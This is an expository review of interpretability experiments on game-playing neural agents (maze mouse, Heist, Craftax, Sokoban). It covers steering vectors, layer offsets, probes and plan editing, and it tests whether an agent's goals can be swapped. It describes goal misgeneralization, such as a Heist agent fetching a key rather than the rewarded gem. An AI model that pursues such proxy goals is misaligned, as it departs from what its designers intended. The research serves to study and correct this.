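Adding the cheese vector, however, did almost nothing. Mini and colleagues therefore dropped the idea that the vector represented a general desire for cheese, since adding it should then have made the mouse pursue cheese more often. They also found that the vector depends on the cheese's location: a vector from one maze works in another with different walls, but only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. Subtracting the vector may therefore hide the cheese from the mouse, in which case the edit might change a belief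 rather than a goal.

Subtraction worked in nearly all of the fifteen networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, each with cheese in a top-right region of a different size. After testing it on one network, Turner had given an 80% probability that it would work in at least seven of the other fourteen. It failed in the network that had always found the cheese in the same corner square and so had never learned to go out of its way for it. The result for the 2 × 2 region was ambiguous because that network seldom pursued cheese. These checks were by eye, on a small number of mazes, so they support the claim that the method generalises across these networks but don't measure how well it works in each.

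### Adding the corner

Turner then looked for a vector that would attract the mouse to the top-right corner. Peli Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more likely to go to the top right when the maze has an open path to the extreme corner. Turner made a copy of a maze, opened such a path in the copy, and ran the network on both versions with the mouse at the start. The top-right vector is the activations for the opened maze minus those for the original.

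Adding this vector to runs in the original maze strengthens the attraction to the corner. In one maze, the unedited mouse settles at a dead end well below the corner, but with the vector added it goes all the way up. The path that Turner opened in the copy is still closed in the original maze, so the mouse gets as close to the corner as the existing corridors allow.

In the same maze, applying half the vector had a minor effect and applying the full vector had a strong one. Multiplying the vector by 5 or 10 changed little more, and the mouse still behaved fairly sensibly. Turner found this puzzling, since activations so far from normal might be expected to disrupt the network's other computations. At 20, the action probabilities became useless. The vector usually has less effect in small mazes, and in one it had none.

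The top-right vector often transfers between mazes, but not always as intended. In one maze, a vector from another maze made the mouse go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. A vector from a very small maze drew the mouse to the centre of a larger one. This may be because a small maze occupies only the middle of the game grid, so its top-right corner is near the centre of the larger maze. If so, the vector partly encodes a position on the grid. Mini and colleagues suggest instead that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner and that adding the vector raises that priority, but it is hard to explain by priority alone why the mouse went to the centre.

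### Why each vector works in only one direction

Subtracting the top-right vector doesn't make the mouse less likely to go to the corner. The two vectors therefore have opposite asymmetries.

| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Almost none | The mouse mostly ignores the cheese |
| Top-right | The mouse goes to the corner more often | Almost none |

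Turner had no explanation for either asymmetry. Both vectors may switch something on or off, so that an edit has little effect when the maze has already set that switch the same way. The test mazes contained cheese, so subtracting the cheese vector could remove the cheese signal, but adding it would only repeat a signal already present. They had no open path to the extreme top-right corner, so adding the top-right vector could supply the signal for such a path, but subtracting it would have nothing to remove.

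This explanation would be easy to test. If it is right, adding the cheese vector in a maze without cheese should attract the mouse to where the cheese used to be, and subtracting the top-right vector should weaken the pull of the corner in a maze where the path is open. Each edit would have to work at squares other than the start, because the arithmetic guarantees the result at the start square. If either edit failed, the asymmetry would need another explanation.

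The two successful edits can be combined. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same run, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner. This surprised them because the network had never been trained to cope with even one such change, and the two could easily have interfered with each other. They give examples but don't report how often the combination works. It is also a fairly weak test of whether edits can be combined freely, because these two push the mouse in compatible directions.

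### How the edits fare on the four tests

The edits change the mouse's destination, though not every time. The best evidence is that the edited network scores higher than the unedited one at every distance from the corner route. A count of how often the mouse reaches the target and stays there would strengthen this evidence, because the score also counts runs in which the mouse only passes through.

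The mouse also largely keeps its skill at navigation after an edit. It follows corridors to its new target, including around walls, and when an edit fails it usually still navigates competently to the corner. Mini and colleagues point out that editing one channel makes it inconsistent with the others about where the cheese is, which could have disrupted navigation if the network located other things relative to the cheese. Very large edits do destroy the skill.

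Redirection works least well for arbitrary targets. An experimenter can pick any cell of channel 55, which gives far more options than switching between the cheese and the corner, but many of these targets don't attract the mouse strongly enough to redirect it. The vectors offer fewer options because they mainly strengthen or weaken the pull of destinations that the unedited mouse already pursues.

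None of the edits involves retraining. Only their size was tuned, and for the vectors this made little difference, since plain addition and subtraction worked best. The network's weights must therefore already have encoded how to turn a high value in channel 55 into a route.

Together, these results show a partial location swap. They don't show a type swap, because the mazes contained no other kind of object for the mouse to seek. They also aren't good evidence of an objective swap, since a mouse that ignores the cheese isn't avoiding it. One possible exception is the network trained with cheese in a 14 × 14 region, where subtracting the vector seemed to make the mouse weakly avoid the cheese in one maze. Turner suspected that the subtraction was too strong.

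## What happens when the task has several targets in a fixed order?

Researchers can look for a type swap in Heist, another Procgen game, because the agent has four objects to collect: a blue key, a green key, a red key and a gem. A master's student at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, trained a network on Heist and studied how it chooses between the objects.

### What the game rewards

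The gem lies behind as many as three coloured locks. Each lock opens only with the key of its colour, and the agent has to open them in the order blue, green, red. *EnvGen* (2024), which also trains agents on Heist, notes that the game gives a score only for stealing the gem. The agent needs the keys only to reach it. Some levels have no keys, so the agent can walk straight to the gem. In training, the agent therefore had reason to seek each of the four objects at some point, but never the green key while the blue one was still in the maze.

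Such a chain is hard to learn from a single reward at the end. In *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023), an agent trained on Heist with ordinary Proximal Policy Optimization scored 29.6, against 71.0 with the paper's proposed method. The student also used Proximal Policy Optimization but trained for about 800 million steps, and the agent ended with an average reward of 9.99 out of 10. Its network has five convolutional layers, a third as many as the mouse's, followed by a few fully connected layers. A network this small learned the game only when the student generated unlimited new levels instead of reusing a few hundred.

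The student then built a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. Going directly to the gem is the quickest way to the reward, but the agent went to the blue key first about 93% of the time. This fits the definition of goal misgeneralization, since fetching the blue key first had always coincided with progress towards the gem. The mistake reduces the agent's return only slightly. If each arm is ten steps long and the discount factor is 0.999, the discounted return is 9.90 for going straight to the gem and 9.70 for visiting the blue key on the way.

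### Shared channels

To see how the network distinguishes the four objects, the student used a T-shaped maze with the agent at the base and a single object at the end of one arm. The agent walked through the maze once. At each step, the student made four versions of the picture that differed only in the object, and recorded the network's activations on each. Any difference between the four recordings must therefore come from the object.

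The student averaged each channel over its cells and plotted the average at each step. The same channels were active for all four objects, but at different levels. The four lines for a channel rose and fell together, with a roughly constant gap between them. Their average correlation was 0.956 in conv3a, a layer in the middle of the network, and 0.931 in conv4a, the last convolutional layer. The student concludes that the network marks the current target by how active a channel is, not by which channel is active. Mini and colleagues, by contrast, found channels dedicated to the cheese.

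The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The four pictures differ only in one small object, so most of what determines a channel's average is the same in all of them, and the lines would move together even if the network handled the objects quite differently. The gap between the lines might also reflect the object's colour rather than its role as the target, because the only object in the maze is always the target.

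A better reason to believe in shared channels is that the student searched these layers for specialised ones and found none. Part of the search used sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a layer's activations using a larger set of units, with only a few active at a time. If the layer stored four overlapping signals, an autoencoder might separate them. The student trained five autoencoders for each of the two layers, with four times as many units as channels, and the agent played about as well on the reconstructed activations as on the originals. The units still responded to several objects at different levels, as the channels had.

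The first layer, conv1a, does have specialised channels. Five detect the blue key with over 90% accuracy, five the red key and three the gem. The network seems to detect the objects separately and then combine the information.

The student also trained linear probes on each layer to read off the current target and the direction in which the agent should move.

| Layer | Accuracy for direction | Accuracy for current target |
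|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 25.1% | 20.0% |
| conv2a | 42.7% | 96.6% |
| conv3a | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| conv4a | 51.7% | 97.6% |
| fc1 | 62.9% | 87.5% |
| fc2 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| fc3 | 21.1% | 20.4% |

The student interprets these figures as evidence of two phases, in which the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers (fc1 to fc3) compute how to reach it. The fall in accuracy for the target after conv4a supports this, but the direction figures barely do, because accuracy at conv3a is about the same as at fc1 and fc2. The probes also seem unreliable at both ends of the network. A probe on the whole of conv1a could ignore every channel except the good detectors, so its 20% probably reflects a poor fit more than missing information. It is also odd that nobody could read the direction from fc3, if that layer determines the network's move.

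### Adding one number to a whole layer

If the level of activity marks the target, raising or lowering that level should change the target. The student tested this in the cross-shaped maze by adding the same constant to every activation in a layer, a method called offset steering. Negative values occur in these layers, so the edit must act before ReLU. At that point a layer has computed Wh + b, and adding a constant c gives

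Wh + (b + c).

The edit is therefore the same as raising every bias in the layer by c. It contains no information about where any object is. If it sends the agent to the green key, the network itself must have located the key.

| Layer | Constant added | Object collected | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 (no edit) | Blue key | 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
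| conv4a | Best value for the gem | Gem | 3% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem | 12.2% |
| conv1a | Best value for the gem | Gem | 50% |

The switch from blue to green in conv4a is about as complete as possible. The agent still navigates competently, although it more often fails to collect anything when the constant is a very large positive or negative number. The student also tried steering vectors like those Mini and colleagues used on the mouse, but they gave far less precise control.

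The other results are less impressive. The student tried a range of constants, so each figure for an edited network is the best of many attempts. An agent that picked an arm at random would find the gem in 25% of trials, so 12.2% is no evidence that the edit selects the gem, even if it is higher than the unedited agent's rate. The constants also follow no consistent pattern across layers. Steering the agent to the red key takes a negative constant in conv4a but a positive one in conv2a. The student concedes that it is hard to know in advance which value will lead to which object.

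The student varied the objects' positions within each arm between trials, but if each object stayed in its own arm, a constant that made the agent favour one direction would produce the same counts as one that made it favour the green key. Shuffling the objects between the arms would distinguish the two explanations.

The 50% for the gem in conv1a is surprising because the agent rarely goes to the gem first. The student suggests that an edit this early bypasses the learned order, since the network has not yet combined information about the objects. A simpler possibility is that the constant disrupts the key detectors. If the network detected no keys, it would process the maze like a level without keys, where going to the gem is correct.

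### Regions still to be visited

To find out why the level of activity should be related to the target, the student next followed the channels through whole episodes. Their average activity jumps up whenever the agent collects something. In channel 18 of conv4a, for example, it rises from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 at the end.

A map of the channel shows strongly negative values along the corridors in the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the values around that object rise to nearly zero, which accounts for the change. The student calls this spatial gating.

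This suggests an edit that stays within the network's normal range. The student set the activations to zero across three arms of the cross-shaped maze and left the fourth alone. The agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the fourth arm in 100% of tests. It still avoided the zeroed arms when the student shuffled the objects between arms.

Editing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of a zeroed region every time. The student found this set by removing channels from the edit one at a time and keeping only those that mattered. Dropping one more channel could lower the success rate by as much as 25%. Because the student selected the set for its perfect score, the set might do slightly worse in mazes of another shape.

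The student describes gating in two ways that don't fit together well. In one, negative values suppress targets that the agent should pursue later, and the suppression lifts as the agent completes each step. In the other, negative values mark places worth visiting. The experiment favours the second description, because the agent stays away from a target when its negative values are set to zero. If those values suppressed the target, setting them to zero should draw the agent in.

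Zeroing gives much stronger evidence than offset steering of how the network normally works, because values near zero occur naturally wherever the agent has finished. The student also edited single cells in single channels and found that different ranges of values drew the agent to different objects, though mostly at values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. The student is also cautious about the offsets, which may redirect the agent through a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

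Most of the results come from one saved version of one small network, trained on one game. The student also found gating in other versions from the same training run, although the roles of individual channels changed from version to version. The contrast with the mouse is also uncertain. The student suggests that a network shares channels when its game has several targets and dedicates some when there is only one. But the two networks also differ in depth and in the levels they trained on, and nobody has trained the small network on the cheese mazes to see whether dedicated channels appear.

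### A new type of target or a later stage?

Zeroing swaps the location the agent heads for. The experimenter chooses a region, and the agent goes there whatever object it contains. Every arm in the tests held an object, so it is unclear whether the agent would also go to an empty arm.

Offset steering is a better candidate for a type swap, because the edit doesn't specify a location and the agent goes to a different kind of object. However, the student's explanation suggests a smaller change. Activations are strongly negative early in an episode, when much of the maze is still unvisited, and they rise as the agent makes progress. Adding a positive constant would make the network's activity resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. The agent would still follow the rule of taking the next object in the sequence, but it would act as if it were further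 along.

On this account, larger constants should take the agent from blue to green, then to red and finally to the gem. In conv4a, only the first step happens. The red key appears when the constant is negative, which should correspond to a stage before the blue key, but there is no such stage. The student suggests that the signal may somehow wrap around, but has no evidence for this. So the account explains the strongest result, the switch from blue to green, but not the red key.

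Leaving the edit on after the agent collects the green key could distinguish a change of stage from a type swap. If the edit moved the agent to a later stage, the agent should go on to the red key and then the gem. If the edit made it seek green keys, it should look for another green key, which could be tested in a maze with two of them. Mini and colleagues suggest that policy networks in general may pursue several goals depending on the context. In Heist, the obvious context is the stage of the game, and an edit that changes the apparent stage can make the agent pursue any target it already has without giving it a new one.

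The agent gets no reward for keys and learned to seek green ones only as a step towards the gem, so even a clean switch from blue to green would replace one means of reaching the gem with another. Redirecting the agent to the gem itself would be more interesting, because it would then pursue what the reward was for instead of following a habit, but the edits work least well for the gem.

### Type swaps in a more open game

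A game without a fixed order gives an agent more reason to keep track of which goal it is currently pursuing. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a preliminary study from June 2025, looked for a signal of the current goal inside an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent earns rewards for a long list of achievements, many of which depend on others. For example, it needs wood to make a crafting table and a crafting table to make a pickaxe. The network is a transformer with about 5 million weights that takes a series of past observations as input along with the current one.

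The researcher trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict what it would do next, including the next achievement it would complete and the next item it would gather or craft. The probes were accurate, but probes trained on the raw observation did just as well, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the next step obvious. Steering the agent with the probes' vectors did not make it pursue other goals. The researcher concludes that the agent doesn't represent explicit goals in its activations.

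That conclusion may be too broad. In Heist, steering vectors also worked poorly, but adding a constant to a whole layer worked much better. The Craftax experiments didn't test that edit, so they are evidence against only one way of steering the agent.

Changing the weights worked better. The researcher first trained the agent further on a new reward, such as one given only for killing cows or only for making torches, with a heavy penalty on changes to the weights. The researcher then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new reward as the retrained one. For the most part, copying the weights for two rewards together made the agent pursue both.

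This comes closer to a type swap than anything in Heist, and perhaps even to an objective swap, since the new weights come from training on a different reward. But it fails the requirement that an edit work without retraining, because each set of weights took 50 million training steps. The small number of changed weights is not strong evidence of a ready-made place for a goal either, since the penalty pushed training towards small changes. Stronger evidence is that training with five different random seeds changed much the same weights, which would almost never happen by chance. The weights for hunting zombies also overlapped considerably with those for hunting skeletons, which requires similar skills.

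The researcher thinks the weights strengthen reflexes the agent already had, such as mining coal when it is near, rather than redirect any long-term planning. All but two of the new rewards were for things the original game rewards at least once, and those two, placing stone on water and on lava, are useful for getting around. The researcher therefore doubts that the method could point this agent at an arbitrary goal.

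## Do Sokoban-playing agents hold plans that can be rewritten?

The Craftax agent seems to have played largely by reflex, so it may have had no long-term plan for an edit to redirect. Reflexes are much less useful in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there permanently, and a box in a corridor may block the only way to another box. One careless push can make the level unsolvable, so the player has to work out where a push will lead before making it.

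The levels in these experiments have four boxes, four targets and a playing area of 8 × 8 squares. Software generates the levels, so the agent always faces new ones. It receives +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and a small penalty for every step. These rewards stay fixed throughout training.

### An agent with time to compute

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, to solve these puzzles. A ConvLSTM is a convolutional layer with a memory, which is a set of channels that it keeps and updates from one pass to the next. The best-studied DRC has three such layers and runs all three of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. If s is the content of the memory, i is the processed picture of the board and f is one pass through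 the three layers, then the memory at move t is

s(t) = f(f(f(s(t−1), i(t)), i(t)), i(t)).

The network therefore receives the picture again at every tick, and unlike the mouse's network, it can continue a computation from the previous move. Its memory is laid out like the board. In the version studied most closely, each layer stores 32 numbers for every square.

This design does not require the network to plan. Guez and colleagues gave it no rules of the game and no search procedure, and they trained it with a model-free method. They then looked for planning in its behaviour, reasoning that a planner should handle new situations, learn from relatively little data and benefit from extra computation time.

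The DRC did well on all three. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of test levels, compared with 96% for a large network without memory and 84% for an agent designed to simulate the future with a learned model. The DRC had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by 3.5% on levels with seven. When Guez and colleagues limited its training to 10,000 levels, it did only 6.5% worse on new levels than on the ones it had practised, whereas a smaller DRC did 33.5% worse.

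To test whether extra time helps, the researchers kept the agent from moving for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This raised the success rate on a harder set of levels by about 5%. The picture doesn't change while the agent waits, so the gain must come from further computation on the same information. This is some evidence of planning, but it doesn't show what the network computes. A complicated set of learned rules of thumb might also improve with a few more passes.

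### Reading the plan off the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan inside a DRC of their own, which solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They guessed that the network would store its plan as notes attached to squares, and they probed for two features of each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next enter it
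- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it.

Each feature has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the experimenters could fill them in only after the episode ended. A probe that gets them right early in a level is predicting the agent's later actions.

For each of the five values, a probe multiplies the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square by 32 weights and adds up the results. It then predicts the value with the highest total. The probe has only 160 weights, which is too few for it to compute a route by itself. Bush and colleagues also trained probes that read the surrounding 3 × 3 block of squares. As a baseline, they trained both kinds of probe on the raw observation, which lists what is on each square.

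The agent never revisits most squares, so a probe could be highly accurate by always answering "never". The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most instances of a value and rarely reports it wrongly. The results below are the probes' F1 scores averaged over the five values, where 1 is perfect.

| Feature and size of probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw observation |
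|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's direction, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Box's direction, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Agent's direction, 3 × 3 squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box's direction, 3 × 3 squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline was bound to do badly, because its only input is whether the square holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent. The success of the one-square probes on the network's activations is more informative, because where a box will go next depends on the whole board, yet the network stores this information in the activations for a single square. In Craftax, by contrast, probes on the raw observation did just as well as probes on the network.

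Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of upcoming moves. They trained larger probes on a layer's memory of the entire board to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw observation. The plan therefore seems to be a map of which way to go at each square, with no record of when each move will happen.

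When the researchers drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though often with a gap or a wrong turn. In the examples they show, several paths grow at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Some paths disappear when they lead to a dead end, and longer ones replace them.

These pictures are selected examples, but the researchers also measured the improvement across 1,000 episodes. They kept the agent still for the first five steps of each episode, which gave the network fifteen ticks, and applied the probes after each tick. The decoded plan got steadily better at predicting what the agent later did.

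In another test, each level had one box beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earned an immediate reward but sealed the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without any extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three steps of waiting to do as well when it was fourteen squares long. This makes sense if the planned path has to extend backward from the far end, a few squares per tick, before it can affect what the agent does at the entrance.

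Bush and colleagues describe this process as a search that runs in both directions. Whether it counts as a search depends partly on whether the network compares complete alternative plans or just keeps repairing a single one, which the probes can't show.

### Changing the route

To find out whether the agent acts on the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues edited it. Each probe has a set of 32 weights for each value, and these weights also serve as a steering vector. If g is the set of 32 numbers that a layer stores for a square, and w is the probe's weights for "never", then replacing g with

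g′ = g + w

makes the layer's activations encode more strongly that the agent will never enter that square.

The experiments used levels designed with a short route and a long one. In one type of level, the agent has to walk to a region that contains all the boxes and targets. In the other, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either route. Without an edit, the agent takes the short route. It was trained with a discount factor of 0.97, so a ten-step detour reduces the value of the final reward by about a quarter.

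In each edit, the experimenters added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction to one square at the start of the long route until the agent entered that square or pushed the box off it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of a similar size.

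| Route edited | Layer | Probe's vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure covers 200 levels and is an average over five sets of vectors. The team made the 200 levels by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, which gave eight versions of each. Convolutional layers don't treat left and up alike, so the network has to handle each version separately, but the levels are less varied than their number suggests.

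The random vectors did surprisingly well at changing the agent's route. In the third layer, their success rate averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five random sets must have worked in more than 60% of the levels. This is probably because there are only two routes, so almost any disturbance along the short one may push the agent onto the other. The third-layer edits to the box's route are better evidence that the vectors' content matters, since random vectors hardly ever worked there.

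Bush and colleagues edited only one square of the long route, so the agent still had to work out the rest. In their examples, the decoded plan soon contained the whole route, so the network had filled in the remaining path from the edited square. Edits worked less well when they encouraged the long route without also discouraging the short one, especially for the agent's own path. Very large edits also worked less well, probably because they produced activations unlike any the network normally encounters.

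In another experiment, the researchers used edits to help the agent. They built 200 levels with the corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without extra time, and edited the square at the entrance to encode that the agent would walk into the corridor. In the second layer, this edit was highly successful at getting the agent to push the first box out of the way and solve the level. Editing the box's direction worked well in the third layer, but in the second it did no better than a random vector. Because a disturbance is much more likely to spoil a plan than to repair one, these successes are good evidence that the network uses the edited directions as part of its plan.

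### Pacing and harder levels

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found similar plans in a DRC trained for two billion steps (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). Their confirmation is only partly independent, because they adapted their probes partly from those of Bush and colleagues, and the two teams share a member. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box. This lowers its total reward, since each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward in their version of the game, and a loop of four steps also reduces the value of all later rewards by about 11%.

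The researchers suspected that the loops give the network time to finish its plan, and several findings support this. Most loops start within the first five steps of a level, when an incomplete plan is most dangerous. When the researchers kept the agent still for the first six steps, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. The decoded plans are also less accurate when a loop begins, with an F1 score of 51% against 68% at comparable moments. They improve about 60% faster during loops than at other times.

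The team also replaced loops with periods of waiting of the same length. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path for at least the next thirty steps. The walking itself therefore often makes no difference, and the effect comes from the extra ticks. They also retrained the network with a lower penalty for standing still. The agent replaced many of its loops with waiting but spent about the same total time on the two.

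They also trained and tested their probes on harder levels, which earlier DRC agents had failed, and excluded the first five steps, when the plan is still forming. The F1 score was 86.4% for the direction of boxes and 72.3% for the direction of the agent. The box probe correctly predicted more than 90% of pushes fifty steps before they happened.

Taufeeque and colleagues criticise the earlier experiments for relying on handmade toy levels, most of which don't require long-term planning. The criticism is fair for the levels that offer a short route and a long one, since either route solves the level. It is less fair for the corridor traps, where the agent fails unless it looks ahead, and it doesn't apply to the probes, which Bush and colleagues tested on ordinary generated levels.

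The team also argue that adding a probe's weights to the activations is imprecise, because it adds the same amount whatever the network already encodes. Their own edit makes the smallest change that brings the probe's score up to a chosen level. If h is the activations, p the probe's weights for the desired direction and α the chosen level, the edited activations are

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − h·p).

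Here h·p is the probe's current score. If it is 12 and α is 30, the edit raises it by 18. If it is already 35, the edit changes nothing. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero, so that the square doesn't encode two directions at once. They report that they needed this method to get any effect on the hard levels.

They trained four probes this way and measured how often an edit changed the agent's behaviour as intended. The table also gives a best-case figure, for which they tried every alternative and counted a success if any worked.

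| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that many edits to a box's direction fail because the new push would obviously ruin the level. The best-case figure accounts for this, since a box has three alternative directions and usually at least one is harmless. But the figure is weak evidence for their explanation, because if each edit had an independent 49.3% chance of working, at least one of three would work 87% of the time, slightly more than they found.

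Differences between the two experiments could explain why the figure for the agent's direction is low even though success rates on the handmade levels were above 90%. On the handmade levels, the edit covered the whole short route, and the agent lost little by following it. On the hard levels, the edit covered only the agent's current square, and where the agent must walk depends mostly on which box it has to push. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on the planned directions of boxes, and on the agent's planned directions when those of the boxes allow more than one path. In a simple level with two equally good paths, editing the agent's direction determined which one it took.

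Their edits also tend not to last. When they stopped imposing a bad plan, the agent usually made and followed a better one. In one nearly empty level, the agent followed an edit to the box's direction for four steps, then switched to a shorter route when the edit ended at the fifth. One reason may be that the edit changes only one square, while the others still encode a plan that contradicts it. Another is that the network receives the picture of the board at every tick, so it can work out a route to the targets again.

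### A new plan with the same goal

Sokoban-playing agents hold plans that can be rewritten, at least in part. Bush and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level, so every success ended with all four boxes on the four real targets. The edits changed how the boxes got there but not the goal, so they were not location, type or objective swaps.

The difference is harder to see in Sokoban than in the mouse's maze because a Sokoban plan includes a destination for each box. An edit might send a box to the left target instead of the right one, giving that box a new destination. But the agent has to fill every target to finish the level, so another box would go to the right target and the level would end the same way. Agents also change a box's target without any edit. In one example, the decoded plan assigned a box to one target, then reassigned it to another a few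 steps later.

A goal swap would make the agent treat an ordinary floor square as a target. The experimenter would mark the square as a target inside the network, and the agent itself would have to choose a box, find a safe route and leave the box there. If someone put a wall in the way, the agent would look for another route to the false target. Writing a trail of arrows that leads a box to the same square is different because the experimenter supplies the plan, and the agent might well push the box back towards a real target once the edit stops.

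None of these three papers reports an experiment of this kind. Taufeeque and colleagues came closest when they tried to change which target the agent fills next, but this worked only 4.6% of the time. Even a perfect result would have changed only the order in which the agent filled real targets. The failure is also hard to interpret. The probe predicted the next target poorly, so the edit may have missed the relevant signal, or the network may have no separate signal for the next target and just follow its planned pushes.

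Two findings suggest that a real goal swap might be possible. The agent copes with more targets than it had in training, so it hasn't merely learned to fill four. Taufeeque and colleagues also found features in the last layer that mark the target squares and others that mark which targets already have a box. But they don't report editing these features, and it isn't clear whether the network uses them to decide where boxes should go. The picture would also still show the real targets at every tick, so a false target would have to compete with them, much as an edit to the mouse's network had to compete with the real cheese.

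## How does the Sokoban network build its plan, and where do the targets enter?

A false target could redirect a Sokoban agent only if it influenced the process that produces the agent's plans. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered that process in the DRC they had earlier studied with probes. They examined individual channels and the kernels (a convolutional layer's sliding weights) that connect them.

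### Channels that store moves

The team inspected all 96 channels in the network's three layers by eye and found that many of them store part of the plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), the conference version of their paper, calls these path channels. A channel labelled "box right", for example, has a strong value on each square from which a box will later go right. A route is a chain of neighbouring squares, each with a strong value in the channel for the correct direction.

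| Group | Number of channels | What the channels mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave a square |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave a square |
| Combined path | 29 | Moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The move the agent is about to make |
| Entity | 8 | Targets, and in some channels boxes or the agent |
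| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The box, agent and combined groups make up the 59 path channels. The other 37 are non-path channels.

The path channels record roughly when each move will happen, whereas the earlier probes had suggested a map of directions without timing. Short-term channels cover about the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover moves from about ten to fifty steps ahead. If one box has to cross a square going right and another has to cross it later going down, a short-term channel stores "right" for that square and a long-term channel stores "down". Once the first box has moved, "down" passes into a short-term channel.

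To test whether the network relies on these channels to remember its plan, the team erased the information the channels carried over from earlier steps. They replaced the channels' values with those the network would compute from the previous picture alone, starting with an empty memory. On levels of medium difficulty, this lowered the solve rate by 57.6% for the 59 path channels and by 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels. To compare groups of equal size, the team also did the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels therefore seem to hold most of what the network needs to remember about a level.

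However, this test is not informative about the target signal, because targets never move and a network with an empty memory can compute much the same signal from the previous picture. The entity channels could be essential for planning and still appear unimportant in this test.

The team also edited the channels directly, over 10,000 steps, to make the agent take a different action. An edit counted as successful if it could produce any of the alternative actions.

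| What the experimenters edited | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for boxes | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for the agent | 20.7% |

The scores for the next-action channels are unsurprising because these channels come just before the network's output. The score for the box channels is better evidence that the network follows its stored plan. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the agent channels affect behaviour only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and that the score for these channels also includes steps when it is.

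### Building a path

A small level, invented for illustration, shows how the network makes a plan. Blank squares are floor, and walls surround the whole board.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | | agent | | | |
| **Row 2** | | box | | | |
| **Row 3** | | | wall | wall | |
| **Row 4** | | | | target | |
| **Row 5** | | | | | |

The box can reach the target by going down two squares and then right two squares. It can't go right first, because the walls in row 3 block the way down, and a box in column 5 could never leave the edge. In simplified form, the network finds the route as follows:

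1. Kernels that read the picture start path segments. At the box, they activate "down" and "right" on the first squares in each direction. At the target they work backwards, so they activate "right" in row 4, column 3, because a box there should go right.
2. Plan-extension kernels lengthen the segments one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. Most of them continue in a straight line. Others, with smaller weights, add turns by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. The segment going down from the box meets the segment leading right to the target in row 4, column 2.
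3. Negative values stop the segments at walls and targets, since the extension kernels alone would carry them too far. The segment that goes right along row 2 and then turns down runs into the wall.
4. The extension kernels carry negative values as well as positive ones. They pass the negative value at the wall back along the failed segment, which weakens "right" at the box's square. The team call this backtracking.
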